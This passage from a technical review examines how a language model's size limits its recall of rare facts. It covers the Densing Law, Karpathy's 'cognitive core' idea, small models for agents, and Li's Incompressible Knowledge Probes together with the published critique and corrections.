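### Putting chosen material into a small model

If frequency determines what a small model keeps, a developer can add a chosen skill by making it more frequent in the training data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than training a larger model.

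Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, did something similar for facts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and it answered 7 percent correctly. Further training on repeated, unaltered copies of the relevant articles raised the score to 16 percent. The researchers then had the model write its own study material from each article, in forms such as paraphrases and practice questions. Training on about 4 billion words of this material raised the score to 66 percent, about what the original model scored when it was given the right article. The same amount of text produced by a simpler paraphrasing method raised the score to only 26 percent, so the variety of exposures mattered more than their number.

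Shorter wording also helps. Gu and colleagues condensed Wikipedia biographies into entries with a name, birth date and occupation, and added them to the full versions without increasing the biographies' total share of the training text. When the added entries had 30 percent as many tokens as the original biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned 20 times as many facts.

### What happens when everything rare becomes more frequent

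These methods are limited because the shares of the training text add up to 100 percent. In the toy model, a network of width 5 keeps five features whatever their frequencies, so it cannot learn ten rare tasks at once. Raising the frequencies of all ten equally does not change their order relative to one another and only takes room from the common task.

Gu and colleagues ran into this limit with the 1.28 million biographies. When they included all of them in a mixture of mostly web text, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none. When they kept only a random quarter and repeated it more often, the model recalled 23.5 percent of the facts in the full set. With a random half, it recalled 37.5 percent. With 62.5 percent, each biography again appeared too rarely, and recall fell back to near zero. Including too many facts in the training data can therefore leave a small model recalling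 very few of them.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) similarly find in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training text contains more facts than a model can hold, the model learns fewer than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear more often than others. They removed part of the data and evened out how often the remaining facts appeared. A 110-million-parameter model then memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text. Selecting data this way makes better use of a model's capacity, but the developer still has to give up the discarded facts.

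Lin and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The articles behind their 3,449 questions make up about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When they added up to 16 times as many other articles, the model's recall of the original facts dropped substantially. They restored it by making larger parameter changes at each step and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, without extra training on the original articles. The crowding-out view does not predict that more ordinary text would help, and Lin and colleagues do not settle why it did.

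They then trained the model on study material for all 6 million articles. The run used 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as the whole pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure questions, the model's score rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, close to the 24.9 percent of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. SimpleQA draws heavily on Wikipedia, which favours this model. On the broader TriviaQA, its score rose only from 64.3 to 68.5 percent, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.9. With enough training, an 8-billion-parameter model can thus nearly match a far larger one on a selected body of rare facts but still hold less knowledge overall.

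### Many languages in one model

The same limit applies when a model learns many human languages, although these skills overlap. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages worsened predictions in each one, but less so in larger models. According to the paper's fitted formula, a developer can quadruple the number of languages without changing the loss in each by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. Four times as many unrelated facts would need about four times the parameters. Languages need far fewer because they share words, grammar and subject matter, so training on text in one also helps with others.

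Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found even less competition. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with English at 40 percent of the text and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave the smaller languages more weight, the English loss rose slightly over the same range, from 2.675 to 2.707. In another experiment, they kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added English until it made up 60 percent of the text, which hardly affected the other languages.

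These results count against the idea that common material always displaces the rest. However, both studies mostly measured how well models predict ordinary text, and a model can do that well in a language while missing much of what its speakers know. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday practical knowledge directly, with questions that more than 350 researchers wrote by hand. It reports accuracy gaps of up to 68 percent between languages on translations of the same questions. Part of the gap must therefore come from models failing to use in one language what they know in another.

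### Rare programming languages and libraries

Programming languages are closer to the practical know-how that people want from a model, and their rarity is easy to measure. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) lists about 22,000 code repositories for Racket and 81,000 for Julia, compared with more than 10 million each for Python and Java. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) reports a similar gap in CodeNet, a collection of code with 10,800 samples in Julia and 3.2 million in Python.

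Targeted training can make up some of the difference. In *Agnostics* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in rarer programming languages, using reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for producing the right output. On competition-style problems, scores rose from near zero to about 7 percent in OCaml and 15 percent in Fortran, which is still low but better than some of the leading models of the time. The researchers trained a separate model for each language, so the results support adding one chosen skill to a small model but do not show that it could hold all of them together.

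A programming language has regular rules, and a computer can check whether a program works. Knowledge of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, is less regular. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model it tested used only 32 to 39 different Python libraries across hundreds of varied tasks. NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the three most used by every model. We would expect this if common material crowds out rare material, but popular libraries also suit many tasks, and a model may know a rarer library without choosing it.

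Showing a model more examples works only for skills the developer has thought to include. A developer preparing a small model for one company can collect material on the libraries its programmers use. For a general assistant, nobody can list in advance all the odd defaults and error messages users will ask about, but a larger model picks up more of them without anyone having to select them.

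## The view that a small model can reason well and look facts up

If a small model could look up odd defaults and error messages as they came up, its developer would not have to choose in advance which ones to train into it. People who hold this view regard missing facts as a small loss. They argue that reasoning needs few parameters, because the same methods solve many new problems, and that looking up a rare fact takes fewer resources than storing it. They conclude that developers should use parameters for reasoning and leave trivia to search.

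### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has popularised this idea under the name "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*, he posted this on June 27, 2025, and imagined such a model always running on every personal device.

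He gave his reasons that October in a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it develops internal algorithms for solving problems and learning from examples in the input. "You don't need or want the knowledge," he said. He suspects that the knowledge even does harm, because models rely on it and so do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He added that people memorise poorly, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. The small models that Lu and colleagues trained needed far more repetition than that.

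Karpathy attributes the size of current models to their training data. He says most pages in a pretraining dataset are junk, and only a very large model can compress it all: "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work." Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments only partly support him, because junk text slowed learning but took up little of the model's capacity. Karpathy proposes using a capable model to reduce the training text to its "cognitive components", then training a much smaller model on the result, probably by distillation. He guesses that in 20 years a model with about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation, detect when it lacked a fact it was asked for, and search for it.

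Patel was surprised that Karpathy proposed as many as a billion parameters, given how quickly small models had been improving. Karpathy replied that he already felt contrarian for suggesting so few.

### Frontier mathematics in 3 billion parameters

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how far reasoning can be compressed. They started with a 3-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen2.5 family and trained it on problems for which stronger models had each time written several worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in mathematics, code and science. The table compares the resulting model's scores, in percent, with those of three other models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

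| Model | Parameters | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the programming score. In LeetCode contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of VibeThinker's 128 first submissions passed, one more than for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

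Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers is "parameter-dense". It consists of searching, correcting errors and combining steps, and a small model can reuse one compact set of these procedures across many problems. They call open-domain knowledge "parameter-expansive", because each further concept or rare case must be covered separately. They therefore agree with the storage view about facts, and they say that a 3-billion-parameter model cannot replace large general-purpose ones.

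Size explains only part of the gap in science. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker, yet it scored 6 points higher on the science questions and 10 points lower in mathematics, so training material also matters. VibeThinker's best results come from fields where a program can check the answer, which made it possible to reward correct reasoning on a large scale.

### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, claim that small models have been catching up at a steady exponential rate. Their measure is capability density:

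density = N̂(S) / N,

where N is a model's actual size, S is its benchmark score and N̂(S) is the size of the matching reference model.

They estimated N̂ in two steps. First they trained six reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured each model's loss on the benchmark answers, including reasoning steps that GPT-4o had written, and fitted a scaling law like Huang and colleagues', but without the constant L₀:

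L = a / N^α + b / D^β,

where D is again the number of training tokens. Models this small mostly guess at random on the benchmarks, so their scores reveal little. In the second step, the researchers therefore used larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM family to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score.

To find a model's density, they run the two formulas backwards. The curve converts the model's score into a loss, and the first formula gives the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have that loss:

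N̂ = [(L − b / D₀^β) / a]^(−1/α), with D₀ = 1 trillion.

Because of the exponent −1/α, modest improvements in loss produce large gains in effective size. If α were 0.34, for example, halving the size-dependent part of the loss would multiply N̂ by 7.7.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, meaning models that had gone through pretraining but no post-training. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. They then fitted a line to the highest density achieved by each date:

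ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B,

where ρ_max is that density and t is the time in days. The slope A came to about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073, or 95 days. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007. The journal version extended the analysis to 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, as Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports.

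For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral's release with 35 percent as many parameters, compared with the fitted rate's prediction of about 40 percent. If the trend continued, a 3-billion-parameter model would match the scores of a trillion-parameter model with today's highest density in a little over two years.

The scores come from five benchmarks. BBH tests logical reasoning, MATH tests mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test the ability to write short programs. Only MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, mainly tests knowledge, and few of its questions cover rare facts. The law therefore supports the claim about reasoning but provides little evidence about rare facts, on which Li found no comparable gain.

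The cause of the trend is also in doubt. Xiao and colleagues attribute it largely to more and cleaner training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Since the formula assumes a reference model trained on only 1 trillion, a developer can raise a model's density by training it for longer. Benjamin and Lawrence raise this objection in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and criticise the use of tiny reference models. A user with a fixed amount of memory benefits whatever the cause, but longer training will not keep producing equal gains, because the data term in the formula cannot fall below zero. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

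One of their findings casts some doubt on Karpathy's plan to distil the core from a larger model. They compared several distilled or pruned models with their larger originals, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect the others had too little training.

### Fetching facts instead of storing them

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke sets out the case for looking facts up. He asks why a model sorting someone's inbox should run calculations with the parameters that store the plot of *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. If an email mentions the series, searching for a short summary would cost far less than using a model that already knows it. A model small enough to run on a phone could work all day at almost no cost.

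Mixture-of-experts models already avoid part of this waste, but a phone does not have enough memory to hold all the parameters of a large one.

Fetched text may also be more reliable than stored knowledge. Karpathy compares a model's knowledge from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its input to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better with the relevant chapter in its input than from its training alone. Lin and colleagues' tests fit this, since Llama 3.1 8B answered far more of their obscure questions when it had the right article.

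### Models trained on selected text

Developers have been building small models along these lines since 2023. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced phi-1, a Microsoft coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained it for four days on eight graphics processors, using 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The model solved 50.6 percent of the HumanEval problems, and a version with 350 million parameters still solved 45 percent.

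Its successor, phi-1.5, added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on common sense, science and daily life. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) says the researchers started from 20,000 carefully chosen topics. They were selecting knowledge for the model rather than removing it, and the model was likely to lack whatever fell outside those topics.

The approach is now common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a leading model writes the training text, another model grades it, and developers remove any text that overlaps with the tests. Developers also train small models on worked reasoning from larger ones, as Xu and colleagues did.

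OpenAI's open models of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, show a similar profile. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says that they have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters in total and that their training data focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, found them strong on some benchmarks but weak on SimpleQA and on popular culture. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the larger model's gaps, because it has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma-3 27B. We would expect such gaps if its training text left those subjects out.

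The French company Pleias trained *Baguettotron*, a model with 321 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens of synthetic text. Its encyclopedic knowledge comes from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, less than 1 percent of the English edition. Pleias reports that the model beats most others of its size on benchmarks other than coding. According to *SYNTH*, which introduces its training dataset, models with similar or lower scores used 10 to 50 times as much data.

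Karpathy assumes that only large, capable models can write or refine such text. In a small experiment, *synth pretrain very small reasoning models*, synthetic text improved the reasoning of very small models even when another very small model had written it, which suggests that a large model is not always necessary.

### Small models as the default for agents

Agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, may need even less general knowledge. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA argue that small models are powerful enough for most of an agent's calls to a language model, and are easier to adapt and much cheaper than large ones. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

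The paper mainly argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. The agent's instructions limit the model to a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in the fields of a tool call, and the surrounding program accepts only one output format. A developer can record 10,000 to 100,000 calls to the model, remove private data, group the calls by task and fine-tune a small model for each group. The paper cites RETRO as evidence that external information can make up for size. RETRO, a 7.5-billion-parameter model with a text database, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

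The researchers also answer the objection that a large model always understands language better than a small one of the same generation. They say that a small model can be fine-tuned for the task or allowed to reason for longer, and that agents break complex problems into steps too simple to need deep understanding. The last point depends on something being able to divide the problem well. In one of the paper's designs, a large model directs the work and calls small ones for the parts.

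"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates the share of calls that specialised small models could handle in three open-source agents: 60 percent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40 percent for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70 percent for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These figures are judgements, and the paper did not test them by replacing any models. It leaves to large models tasks such as software design, adaptive planning, debugging and handling unexpected errors, where we expect rare practical know-how to matter most.

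The calls that stay with the large model also limit the savings. The paper estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. If all of MetaGPT's calls cost the same at first, moving 60 percent of them to a model that is ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 54 percent. Even free small models would save only 60 percent. The researchers concede that large shared data centres might still be cheaper in some cases, because their operators can keep the hardware busy.

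*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly argues that agents are limited more often by coordinating tools and moving data than by world knowledge. It recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases.

### Knowledge that reasoning may need

Goedecke likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts it will work. He worries mainly that reasoning may depend on a lot of background knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it more generally. If models do the same, removing the examples might remove the technique too.

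Even simple reasoning combines general rules with particular facts. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) points out that to conclude that a dropped pencil will fall, we need to know about gravity and also that pencils are denser than air. The paper distills a model's knowledge of a subject into short lists of reusable statements. These lists covered school science questions more fully than medical ones, possibly because medicine has fewer general principles and more isolated facts. Success in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how small a model can be and still reason well about medicine.

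Goedecke also suspects that good abstractions take up room in a model. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". Finally, he doubts there is much demand for small models. They now outperform GPT-3.5, which people once thought would be transformative on a phone, yet most users still prefer the larger models available online.

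Karpathy accepts part of the first objection. He told Patel that a model needs some basic knowledge, because if it has to look everything up "you can't think in your head". How much it needs is an open question. At 50 bits per fact and 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter core could store 10 million facts in a quarter of its parameters.

### Knowing what to look up

A model may also reason less well with facts it has looked up than with facts it has stored. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) tested models on a puzzle that required searching through many connected facts. A small network that had learned the facts through very long training solved it almost perfectly, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts as text, failed. Those two models are now old, and the small network had trained on only this kind of puzzle, so the result suggests a possible weakness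 rather than a lasting limit.

Errors also add up when a task needs many searches. If each search has a 95 percent chance of returning the right fact and failures are independent, a model that needs 20 facts has only a 36 percent chance of getting them all right.

A model also has to detect when it lacks information, which is the harder problem. Karpathy's core would do so, but Gemma-3 4B described O-Ringen as a martial art without any sign of doubt. Training can teach a model to flag names it doesn't recognise, but gaps in practical know-how often involve no unfamiliar name. Suppose a programmer asks for code that loads a large file with a rarely used library whose default setting silently drops rows beyond a certain limit. The small model writes code that runs without an error. A forum thread explaining the default is easy to find, but nothing in the request suggests looking for it. A model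 that had learned about the default in training could change the setting without a search.

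## Do newer models hold more facts per parameter?

At the Densing Law's rate of improvement, the best new open models match the scores of models about eleven times their size from a year earlier. If this were also true of rare facts, small models would soon know as much as today's large ones. The storage view predicts that they won't, because better training cannot reduce the number of bits needed to store a fact such as a founding year. Li compared these predictions using a question set called Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which he revised in 2026 after two researchers found errors in it.

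### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li took 557 from Wikidata and based 345 on records of computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote 401, and he added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions. About 82 percent of GPT-5's questions ended up in the two easiest tiers, however hard he asked it to make them, because a model cannot write questions about facts it doesn't know. The questions about scientists ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a model that guesses a popular subfield gets at most half the credit.

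Li set the tiers by testing six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs in tier 4, for example, if the landmark with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and the one with 32 billion did not. He dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

| Tier | Smallest landmark to answer | Example | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
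|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? | 7 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the *Enigma Variations*? | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen3, 32 billion | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235 billion | What is Peter Druschel's research subfield? | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 22 |
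| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | What is Jeffrey Helt's research subfield? | 8 |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? | 2 |

The last column comes from 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, and the line that best fits all 93 is

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N,

where the score is in percent and N is the number of parameters in billions. A model ten times larger therefore scores about 16 points higher. The line predicts 47.0 percent for Gemma-3 27B, which scored 46.5, and 33.8 percent for Gemma-3 4B, which scored 33.0. R² is 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores.

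The slope of this trend mostly reflects how Li spaced the questions. Li set the tiers so that the half-billion-parameter landmark model answers only tier 1 and the trillion-parameter one answers tiers 1 to 5. That difference of four tiers out of seven is 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or 17 points per tenfold increase. The close fit is more informative, because 88 of the 93 models played no part in setting the tiers. When Li estimated each model's size from a line fitted to the other 92, half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size and 86 percent were within a factor of 3.

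### Recall at a fixed size, 2023 to 2026

To see whether newer models know more for their size, Li added the release date to the formula and fitted it to 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months.

Here β₂ is the number of points that models of a fixed size gain each month. The fitted β₁ was 14.9, so a model twice as large scores 14.9 × log₁₀ 2, or 4.5 points, higher. If the Densing Law applied to these facts, newer models would gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 1.29 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

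This gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the Densing Law's rate, but slow progress is still possible. At 0.13 points a month, the number of parameters needed for a given score would halve in about three years, or in about 14 months at the upper end of the interval.

Some model families did improve. In Li's results, Gemma-2 27B scored 42.8 percent, Gemma-3 27B 46.5 percent and Gemma-4 31B 47.0 percent. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found that Gemma-3 models did better than earlier Gemma models on both knowledge and reasoning tests. Within most families, though, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores did.

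Li then measured the change over time on four well-known benchmarks, using scores that developers had published:

| Benchmark | Open models | Monthly gain at fixed size, in points | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

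Scores rose faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. For models of a given size, scores rose about 24 points in a year on GPQA Diamond and almost not at all on SimpleQA. However, ten models are too few to measure a slow trend, and developers may train their models for benchmarks whose scores they plan to publish. SimpleQA is mainly useful here as a check on Li's test, because other people wrote its questions and it gives the same result.

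A more recent model shows the same contrast. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on a general index of model ability, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind the index, also runs a test of factual knowledge, with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, found that larger models generally answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8 27B got 17.3 percent right on the current version.

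Newer closed models also hold more facts, but their developers don't disclose their sizes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) had nine OpenAI models write down facts about 200 people, places and other subjects. A combined measure of accuracy and coverage rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, though some newer models scored lower than older ones. The newer models could be larger, better trained or both, so the result doesn't show how many facts they hold per parameter.

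### Total and active parameters

Li's set of open models includes 41 mixture-of-experts models. Total parameter count explained 67 percent of the variation in their scores, while active parameter count explained 41 percent. For example, Gemma-4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters in total and about 4 billion active, scored 45.2 percent. That is close to the 47.0 percent scored by Gemma-4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token, and far above the 33.0 percent scored by Gemma-3 4B.

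The difference between 67 and 41 percent exaggerates the advantage of total over active parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so the active count varies too little to explain much of the variation. In the first version of Li's study, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters, a difference of about 13 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence still accept Li's conclusion, because a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as much as an ordinary model of that size, and far more than an ordinary model with 37 billion.

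Controlled training runs support this too. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of mixture-of-experts models with the same computing budget but different total and active parameter counts. Performance on memorisation tasks improved as total parameters increased. Reasoning depended on computation per token and on having enough training text for the model's size. Among models with the same loss, those with more active computation reasoned better. A developer can therefore add knowledge to a model without greatly increasing the computation per token.

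The evidence is less clear on how a mixture-of-experts model compares with an ordinary one of the same total size. In Li's data it scores 2 to 4 points higher, but *Predictable Confabulations* finds that it recalls scholarly references less well than its total size would suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li also found somewhat lower capacity in their experiments. Developers have released few ordinary models with more than 100 billion parameters, so there is little to compare at the sizes where mixture-of-experts models are most common.

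### Why the test cannot size closed models

Li's study first attracted attention for its estimates of the sizes of closed models. Reversing the formula turns a score into a size:

N = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9).

The exponent makes the result very sensitive to small errors, because a score that is 5 points too high doubles the estimated size.

The first version used a different scoring rule and estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. A correct answer earned one point, a refusal zero and a wrong answer minus one. Li wrote that a tier's score could fall below zero, but Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis and found that his code raised every negative tier score to zero. A model that got 5 questions right and 95 wrong in a tier of 100 should have scored −90 percent, but the code recorded 0.

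This floor mostly helped small models, which often answer wrongly instead of refusing. Removing it lowered the average score of models below 1 billion parameters from about 5 percent to −39 percent, but that of models above 500 billion only from 57 to 51 percent. The floor therefore flattened the line, which rose 15 points per tenfold increase in size instead of about 28. On a flatter line, each point by which a closed model beats the open ones adds more to its estimated size.

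Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard ones. In a quarter of the questions about scientists, at least two researchers with well-cited work shared the name. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. After they removed these questions and the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters and the margin of error widened. They gave this figure to show that reasonable changes to the method could move the estimate by a factor of six, and do not regard it as the model's true size.

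Three of Li's findings held up in all their checks. Recall rose with the logarithm of size, total parameters predicted it better than active ones, and models of a fixed size did not improve noticeably over time. To check the time trend, they allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out the landmark models, and scored the answers with and without the floor. In every version, the monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero. However, they object to Li's claim to have "falsified" the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts.

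Li accepted the criticism. He replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, that nobody else had reviewed them, and that he should have published a range instead of a single number. In the revised version, a wrong answer scores zero, the same as a refusal, so no tier can have a negative score and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions, using a somewhat different rule from Benjamin and Lawrence's, and now gives a range for each closed model. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, with a central estimate of 4.7 trillion.

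Even this range depends on the scoring rule. When Li subtracts a point for each wrong answer and applies no floor, the same answers give a central estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters. His line also has only two data points at a trillion parameters or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models are extrapolations. The test cannot establish a closed model's size, but it can distinguish a model that recalls as much as a typical open model with 10 billion parameters from one that recalls as much as a trillion-parameter model. It can also compare groups of models whose sizes developers have published, and the time trend requires only that comparison.

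### How refusals distort the scores

Some models decline to answer when their confidence is low, and no scoring rule fully corrects for this. Suppose two models each hold the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The first guesses at the other 50 and gets 5 right by luck. The second declines to answer those 50 and also declines 10 that it could have answered correctly. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the first model scores 55 and the second scores 40. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first scores 10 and the second still scores 40.

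This effect can be large, as it is in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 percent. The older model refused 15 percent of the tier 5 questions, and the newer one refused 85 percent. The newer model may still hold most of the facts the older one held, but Li could not measure that directly. His formula also gives an estimate of 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, because the later versions refused more often. Li therefore treats his estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

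Penalizing wrong answers can reverse which model is estimated to be larger. When Li subtracted two points for each wrong answer, his estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while his estimate for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses to answer, fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

Rankings change in the same way on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis publishes both the percentage of correct answers and an index that subtracts a point for each wrong one. Llama 3.1 405B ranked above larger versions of Kimi K2 on the index because it guessed less often. The percentage correct is a better measure of how much a model has stored, preferably read alongside the number of refusals.

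Refusals could also have hidden real progress in Li's test over time. If newer open models refuse more often, a scoring rule that treats refusals as ignorance will underrate them, but one that penalises wrong answers will favour them. Li's first version penalised wrong answers and gave a change of −0.10 points a month, and his revised version has no penalty and gives +0.13. The models and questions differed slightly between the versions, but both results are close to zero, so refusals are unlikely to be hiding a large gain.

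### Evidence from scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations* measures recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, rather than using a fixed list of questions. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automated service checked each one's title, authors, year and other details against bibliographic databases. Another model judged whether the reference suited the topic.

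The checking service agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real. One of the paper's authors co-founded the service, so the other authors ran this comparison and excluded his ratings.

The paper explains the results with its signal-to-noise rule, under which a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the noise from other facts stored in overlapping form. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so this noise decreases as n grows. The signal from a fact gets stronger the more often the fact appears in the training text. If the signal is proportional to the fact's frequency f, the model recalls the fact when

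f > c / √n,

where c is a constant. If n also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model 100 times larger can recall facts 10 times rarer. Gu and colleagues measured a much faster rate in their training experiments, where a model only ten times larger learned facts about 14 times rarer. The two studies agree that larger models reach rarer facts, but the exact rate is still uncertain.

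Taking logarithms turns the ratio of signal to noise into a sum, with one term for the model's size and one for the topic's frequency. The researchers converted this sum into a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). They chose the curve for convenience, and other curves would also be consistent with the argument. The fitted formula is

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

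where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of published works on the topic. For a topic with 10,000 works, it gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion.

The formula explains 60 percent of the variation among 16 ordinary models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, based on 3,661 of the references. Size alone explains 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. The fit excludes mixture-of-experts and closed models, but recall rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models overall.

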